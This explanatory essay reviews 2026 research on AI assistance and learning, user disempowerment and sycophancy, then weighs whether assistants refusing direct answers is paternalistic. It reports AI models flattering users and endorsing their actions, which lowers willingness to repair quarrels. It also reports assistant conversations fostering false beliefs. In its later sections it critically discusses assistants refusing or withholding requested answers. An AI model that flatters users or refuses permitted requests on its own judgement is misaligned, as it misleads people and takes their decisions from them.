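In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave 585 adults 11 fraction problems, followed by three more to solve without AI. About half the adults had an assistant for the first 11 that already had the solutions. The AI group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group 77%. Within the AI group, people who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and people who had asked for hints solved 76%. But those who had ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group, though both had practised without AI. At least part of the difference between users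 was therefore probably due to differences between the people themselves, rather than how they used the assistant.

Liu and colleagues also report that people gave up more readily after using AI. In the first experiment, AI users skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group, but the method of excluding weak participants may have inflated the gap. In the larger experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the participants wanted to learn. They earned $3.40 whatever they answered, so those who took the AI's answers may not have acted against their own goals.

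### Trials that found a benefit

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with ordinary chatbots. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test right afterwards. Some of them broke the rules during that test, and excluding those students lowers the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, with no AI and no rule-breaking, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, though the evidence for that gain is weaker (p = 0.068). Across 14 other studies they collected, the average gain was 0.19 standard deviations.

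The largest of the recent trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to get them immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile, though the range of plausible values is wide (0.06 to 0.59). Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, but the trial can't show whether that rule, some other feature or the instructors' extra effort made the difference. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI models instructed to plan lessons and tutor produced the same gains as human tutors on the GRE, an American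 entrance exam for graduate study.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of help depends on which part of the work it replaces. Mathematics students who copy solutions skip the practice they need for the exam. Contractor and Reyes's students knew a test was coming, and most used AI to explain concepts. They spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The 9% of AI users who used it only to write for them submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote on their own a week later.

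Better evidence comes from experiments in which everyone uses the same tool and a randomly chosen group is steered towards a particular way of using it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering learners towards hints, structure or their own notes raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not improve their exam results.

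### Advice that weakens a user's judgement

There is no exam for whether someone still makes her own decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of the problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They used Claude models to flag conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't hers, or with actions that don't fit her values. Some of their figures describe a risk, and others describe something that a user appears to have done:

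| What the classifier looked for | Evidence | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A severe risk of false beliefs | What the assistant said, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% |
| A false belief the user took up | The user accepted it or acted on it | 0.048% |
| An action that didn't fit the user's values | The user expressed regret, for example | 0.018% |

The second figure isn't a share of the first, because it includes conversations where the risk was only moderate. The third comes to about 270 conversations. Typically, someone sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted, then regretted it and made comments like "it wasn't me". Many people who regret a message never come back to mention it, so Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher. But people also regret messages they write themselves, and the study has no comparison group to show how much the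 assistant added to the regret. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones got more approval than average. Approval was lower where users showed regret, but above average where they had adopted a false belief. Users can therefore give high ratings to conversations that harmed them if they haven't noticed the harm, and lower ratings if they have. This pattern need not carry over into training. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores answers for training, it neither favoured nor discouraged the risky ones overall.

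Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too much, provide causal evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. Those who got flattery rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

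In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants also trusted the flattering model more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. The researchers measured what people said they would do, so the experiment doesn't show how many people failed to apologize as a result. But people who ask about a quarrel usually want an outside opinion, and these participants preferred the model that was worse at giving one.

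### Whose decision it is

If help can harm the person who asks for it, an assistant might refuse, or give only hints whatever she requests. The objection is that this is paternalistic, because the decision belongs to the user even when the assistant is right about the harm. A student with three deadlines tonight may know what she loses by taking the answer to one problem, and prefer to spend the hour on the other two. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's considered preferences, rather than their impulses, as the real ones. That seems fair for a man watching his tenth video, but "just give me the answer" could express either an impulse or a considered preference, and the assistant can't tell which from the words alone.

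Sharma and colleagues set out to study the harm from too much deference, but they raise a similar worry: an AI can also disempower a user by replacing her value judgements with its own, even with good intentions. They don't count every lost skill as a loss of control. For example, a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where he wants.

A defender of intervention could reply that people misjudge what AI does to them. Contractor and Reyes asked students to estimate its effect on their score in the second test. Those who had worked without AI thought it would have added 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9. Those who had used it estimated 3.0 points. One session followed by a test was enough to make the average estimate about right, which is a reason to give people the facts instead of deciding for them. But most users never get such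 a test, so they may go on misjudging.

Another reply is that no way of answering is neutral, since an assistant that always gives the full solution first also affects how much students learn. That is true, but a user can change a default by asking, whereas a refusal leaves her no choice.

The objection is weaker where someone else has the authority to decide. An instructor who gives a class a tutor that withholds answers is setting coursework, which is part of an instructor's job. The objection also doesn't justify flattery. If a user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister, an assistant that tells her she probably wasn't has answered her question without taking any decision away from her.

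### Ways to leave the choice with the user

An assistant has several options between refusing and silently complying. It could give the answer and offer to explain it, which takes a hurried user almost no time. The two engineers who asked about their code after the AI had written it took less than five minutes longer than those who handed the AI the whole task, and scored far better. But they were curious enough to ask, and an offer does little for someone too tired to take it up. The written guidance changed students' habits but not their exam results, which suggests that gentle prompting may not be enough.

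The assistant could instead ask once, "Do you want the answer, or do you want to work it out with hints?" Refusing is so presumptuous because the assistant doesn't know which the person wants, and asking settles that. But the reply depends on when the assistant asks. A student is likely to answer on impulse at midnight before a deadline, and more likely to give a considered answer at the start of term.

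Letting users state a standing goal, such as "I'm learning this, so give me hints first," can spare them repeated questions. Suppose a student brings 40 problems in a term and wants to learn from 30 of them. If the assistant asks about each problem, she has to answer 40 questions. With a standing goal, she states it once and makes ten exceptions. Anthropic notes that learning modes already exist in Claude Code and ChatGPT. The hint-giving tutor in Bastani and colleagues' trial is close to such a mode, but the researchers assigned it to the students. When use is voluntary, the people who choose such a mode may be those who need it least.

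The assistant also needs a way to respond when the student wants to drop a standing goal. If it gives way at the first "just tell me", the goal hardly restrains her, but if it never gives way, she is bound by a decision she made in September, whatever she has learned since. She can settle this when she sets the goal, for instance by asking the assistant to remind her once and then comply. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reminder lowers p. If p fell from 5/6 to 1/2 in the earlier example, the user's gain would rise from 0 to 4, but his visit would shrink from 10 items to 6, so a company that judged the feature by usage would conclude that it had failed.

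Finally, the assistant could follow the request and tell the user what she loses by it. This respects her decision and gives her a reason to reconsider, but the loss from one answer is tiny and hard to know. An engineer can't tell from a 17-point gap between two groups what she will lose by accepting one fix, and users would soon stop reading a warning that came with every answer. The loss is easier to see over many requests. Liu and colleagues describe a mentor who helps a student with one coding problem after another, then realises that the student is only learning to rely on help, and says so. An assistant could do the same after the tenth problem: "I've written the solution to nine of these. Do you want to try the next one first?" For the shop owner, it might give the profit figure each month as she asks, and in the third month offer to show her which two lines of the accounts it comes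 from.
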